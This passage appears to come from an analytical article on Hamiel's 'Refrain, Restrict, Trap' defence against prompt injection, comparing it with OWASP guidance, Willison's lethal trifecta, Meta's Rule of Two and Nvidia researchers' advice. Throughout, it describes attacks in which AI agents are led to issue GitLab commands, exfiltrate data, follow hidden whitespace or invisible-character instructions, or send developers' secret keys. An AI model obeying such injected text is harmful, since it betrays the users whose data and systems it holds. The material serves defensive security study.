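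The CodeRabbit finding does not test Hamiel's claim about models, because the attack did not rely on manipulating a model. In July 2025, Hamiel told The AI Summit about the research he and Amiet were to present at Black Hat, saying, "Pretty much all of our use cases didn't use prompt injection". He added that most AI security is ordinary application security. The case does support limited permissions and isolation for every component, whereas RRT concentrates on the LLM.

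An earlier attack on a second company's product, which did use prompt injection, gives slightly more direct evidence. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) describes getting the LLM in Qodo Merge, another code review tool, to write a comment that the hosting site GitLab would treat as a command. GitLab would then run the command with the tool's permissions, which could be greater than the attacker's. This is the confused deputy problem that David C describes, and tighter permissions would have limited the harm whatever the model wrote.

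Most of Amiet's later attacks on Qodo were conventional, and they are relevant to Trap. Qodo responded to one by blocking a list of settings. Amiet bypassed the list, Qodo extended it, and he bypassed it again. Qodo stopped these attacks only by turning off the underlying feature. So a fixed rule that tries to list everything bad can be as easy to bypass as an AI filter, even when the input is a configuration setting rather than free-form language. A list of what is allowed, like the refund assistant's five labels, avoids this problem.

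Amiet also twice obtained a key with full administrator rights over a Qodo cloud account. Qodo replied that the key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet pointed to items there with "prod" in their names, and Qodo said these were misnamed. He reports that Qodo had fixed all the flaws by October 2025.

### What has aged

Hamiel's warning against agents, which he based partly on how unreliable LLMs were in 2023, has aged the most of all his advice. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, and installing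 and testing software. Consumer agents send email and make purchases.

A company that refrains from all this gives up far more than it would have in 2023. Hamiel's three questions for Refrain still work because developers can answer them again as models improve, but his flat advice to avoid agents stays the same.

Reliability is also a poor guide to security. GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a difficult test of computer use, but that score doesn't measure how well it resists an attacker. Rehberger's attack depended on the model being capable enough to get around an obstacle on its own and reach his code.

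The abilities people give up by abstaining also make a successful injection worse. In 2025 researchers showed with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, that an injection could take data out of the system without the user doing anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser agent to an agent's stored memory.

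A hypothetical example shows how greater potential damage can offset a lower success rate. Suppose an injection against a 2023 chatbot worked half the time and did €10 of damage, for an expected loss of €5 per attack. If an attack on a 2026 agent works only 2% of the time but can spend €2,000 from the user's account, the expected loss is €40, eight times as much. A €100 spending limit would reduce that to €2 without changing the model, and the agent could still do the user's shopping.

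## How did others in security receive the proposal?

Few people have publicly responded to RRT itself. Other security writers have given much of the same advice since 2023, but Hamiel helped write the most prominent account of the three steps.

### The essay with Gary Marcus

That account is the August 2025 essay on coding agents. Marcus had just been to Black Hat, where he met Hamiel and heard a talk by two Nvidia researchers, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang, that left him wondering whether there was any realistic way to keep coding agents from being a massive security risk. The essay's favourable mention of RRT is not independent, because Hamiel co-wrote it with Marcus. Both men refer to themselves in the third person, so the passage can read like Marcus's verdict on a colleague who had been right for two years.

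The essay is also fairly muted about RRT. It calls the approach "an attempt to mitigate these attacks" and ends with the Nvidia researchers' precautions on autonomy, guardrails and file access. Marcus and Hamiel compare even the two together to telling people in a fancy Paris neighbourhood to lock their doors and put some lights on timers, which is good advice but may not keep out motivated thieves if the goods are valuable enough.

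They don't aim this doubt at RRT by name, but it applies to most of Restrict and Trap, since limits on autonomy and file access are forms of Restrict and guardrails belong to Trap. The comparison to a lock fits guardrails better than limits on access, because a lock makes a burglary less likely, whereas an agent with no secret keys on its machine is more like a flat with nothing to steal.

The essay also suggests why RRT drew so little notice. Hamiel had learned that abstract warnings don't persuade security people but exploiting a vulnerability in a real system does, so he and Amiet attacked real code review tools. SC Media's report on their Black Hat talk fits this view. It covered the CodeRabbit flaw and Hamiel's advice to treat AI agents "like drunk robots", but didn't mention RRT.

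### What programmers objected to

Programmers discussed the essay at length on a technology forum. Their comments are a sample of practitioners' opinion and carry no expert authority. Many were about the quality of AI-written code, and some about Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs.

One commenter quoted the three steps in full, endorsed them "a thousand billion times" and added that the advice was about ten years old. Hamiel had made a similar point in his 2023 post, where he described isolating applications and distrusting outside data as lessons developers should have learned long ago, and likened Trap to traditional input and output validation. These old rules matter more with LLMs. Developers can fix an SQL injection bug, so least privilege is a second line of defence in case they miss one. If nobody can fully fix prompt injection, limiting permissions becomes one of the main defences.

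Another commenter argued that most attacks succeed because developers put arbitrary retrieved text into the system or developer role, where it looks like a trusted instruction. The commenter wrote that training had steadily made models better at respecting roles, and that many attacks would fail if AI companies treated role separation as a benchmark they could win. One person objected that no current model could separate the roles reliably. Another expected prompt injection to get harder, but thought that attackers would improve too and that the architecture of LLMs would make it impossible to eliminate the whole category.

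Hamiel's finding that injection still worked with correct labels only partly answers the commenter, who had claimed that better roles would stop many attacks, not all of them. Later results from role training give that claim some support. The commenter's comparison with an operating system is weaker. An operating system keeps ordinary programs away from its core, the kernel, and the processor enforces that boundary whatever a program contains, whereas a model has only been trained to follow its labels. But the commenter did find a gap in RRT, because Hamiel never tells developers which role to use for untrusted text, and keeping a stranger's email out of the system prompt takes almost no effort.

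A third commenter called the security community's negativity about LLMs "very short sighted" and expected LLMs' error rate to fall below that of humans, as with self-driving cars. The comment was mainly about mistakes in AI-written code, whereas Hamiel was concerned with deliberate attacks. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a model can resist those. Hamiel also limited his complaint about reliability to "LLMs today", which allows for improvement. The commenter had some basis for seeing negativity, though, since Hamiel's post blames the hype about agents on "AI Hustle Bros".

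Several people doubted that anyone would check what agents do. One had watched a streamer build a game with an AI tool and let it run any command. The commenter pointed out that, to someone who can't read code, a command that searches files looks much like one that deletes everything. This is a problem for the human approval in Restrict, though Hamiel treats approval only as a fallback for applications with elevated permissions. A professional developer who controls those permissions can avoid granting them, but a hobbyist who can't judge a command probably can't choose safe permissions either and depends on the toolmaker's defaults.

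Another person found it odd to call the problem a "security nightmare", because hurried developers also accept malicious code from human strangers. Someone pointed out in reply that the attack need not involve bad code. Malicious documentation could get an agent to send the developer's secret keys to an attacker while it worked, so reviewing the finished code would be too late.

### Citations of the 2023 post

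The best-documented recognition comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the top ten security risks for developers. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications since 2023. In a draft from July of that year, OWASP (2023) included Hamiel's post among 11 references on prompt injection. OWASP (2023) kept the post in the October version, as did OWASP (2024) in the next edition. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the web version of that edition's entry, still listed it in June 2026. A reading list on LLM security indexed by Ecosyste.ms also includes it.

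The July draft, which came out within about two months of Hamiel's post, makes nearly the same argument and also recommends controls outside the model. That doesn't establish that OWASP got the argument from him, because the entry doesn't credit ideas to particular references, and its reference list also includes the paper by Greshake and colleagues and posts about ChatGPT plugins that make some of the same points. None of these versions mentions RRT in its entry on prompt injection. The 2024 edition carries a notice that OWASP does not endorse the sites it links to.

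OWASP gives some advice of the kind Hamiel rejected. The first measure in its 2024 edition is a restrictive system prompt that, among other things, tells the model to ignore attempts to change its core instructions. Hamiel called such instructions begging. Least privilege, which came first in both 2023 versions, is now fourth. OWASP doesn't say that the order reflects importance, but a developer who adopts only the first measure would be relying on the one Hamiel trusted least.

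None of the three lists of measures against prompt injection includes leaving the LLM out. IBM does say avoiding LLMs entirely is the only way to prevent the attack, which matches Hamiel's "100% guaranteed" version of Refrain, but it adds that organisations need not give up LLM applications.

OWASP also warns, as RRT does not, that a compromised model can hide or alter information before the user sees it, because the model sits between the application and the user. For example, if an assistant asks its user to approve a payment and describes the payment in its own words, an injection could change both the payment and the description. Human approval is much safer if ordinary code displays the actual amount and recipient.

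OWASP's leaders have since put more weight on containment. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead the 2026 edition, tell developers to contain the damage from a compromised model instead of trying to build one that nobody can fool. Hamiel took that position in 2023, but by 2026 many others held it too.

Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in that edition, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). According to TechFeed, practitioners' votes make up about 75% of the ranking and incident data 25%, so the top place mostly reflects what practitioners worry about. Developers have many demonstrations to go on but few recorded losses, which makes the weighing in Refrain harder.

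### Similar rules from other people

Simon Willison reached a similar view in the same year. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* (December 2023), he told developers to assume that an attack can succeed and to limit the "blast radius", or the damage it can do. For example, he suggested making links clickable only if they lead to domains the developer controls. This is the kind of fixed output rule that works best in Trap, and it closes one route by which a user might hand data to an attacker.

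In June 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collects the private data and sends it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The trifecta belongs under Restrict, where it is more precise than Hamiel's question about whether the LLM affects one person or many. An assistant that reads one employee's email and can send replies seems low-risk by Hamiel's question because it affects only that employee's account, but it has the whole trifecta. The trifecta covers only theft, so an agent with no outside connection could still follow an injected instruction to delete its user's files.

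Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers more of this. According to Willison, it draws on his trifecta and on a Google Chrome rule for code that handles untrustworthy inputs. Meta's version says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

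Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, a time limit much like Hamiel's qualifier "today".

A developer can check an application against this rule faster than against anything in RRT, but the rule doesn't measure how much damage is possible. As a whole, the refund assistant described earlier has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, opens customers' accounts and pays out money. Yet its model can only choose a label, and the shop has capped automatic refunds at €500 a day. An agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a public website, with no access to anything private, would pass because it has only two of the properties, but an injection could make it deface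 the site. A developer who asked Hamiel's question about how many people an action affects would notice that risk.

Lynch and Harang gave some of the most practical advice in their Black Hat talk. In one of their demonstrations, which Marcus and Hamiel describe, blank space in a code repository pushed instructions so far to the right that a user probably wouldn't see them. When the user asked a coding agent to work with the repository, the agent followed the hidden instructions. Another demonstration used a file of standing instructions for the coding tool Cursor. The file appeared to contain only a request to write secure code, but it also had instructions in invisible characters. A simple Trap rule that strips invisible characters would stop the second attack but not the first, which used ordinary text.

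Harang recommended the traditional measures of sanitising inputs and restricting access, and SC Media reports three further rules. The first, "assume prompt injection", is the premise of RRT. Hamiel ended his 2023 post by saying that the best approach was to assume much the same thing.

The second rule is that if the LLM can see something, the attacker can use it. This fits Restrict and gives developers a clear test for exposed data. For example, a payroll file in the model's input counts as exposed even if the system prompt has an instruction not to reveal it.

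The third is "Once tainted, always untrusted." Hamiel tells developers to take in less untrusted data but says little about what to do after some gets in. Under Harang's rule, everything the model produces from then on is suspect, because the model will reuse the malicious data. The rule also shows a weakness in applying the Rule of Two to each session separately. If an agent reads a malicious web page in one session and saves notes for the next, the second session starts with tainted material even if it never goes online.

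None of this shows that RRT influenced the other rules. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, credits Willison for the trifecta, and Meta's rule builds on Willison and Chrome. The one documented link between Hamiel and the Nvidia researchers shows influence in the opposite direction, since his essay with Marcus passes on their advice.

By August 2026 Willison's advice on agents was close to Restrict, with some monitoring added. He agreed with Johann Rehberger, whose attack he was discussing, that a sandbox was the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker. The recommendations were to restrict the agent's network access, monitor it and keep credentials and home directories out of its reach. A reader then pointed out that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the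 website. Willison accepted the correction and called the attack a "confused environment attack". The advice to use a sandbox still applied, because a sandbox limits the damage an agent can do however the attacker misleads it.
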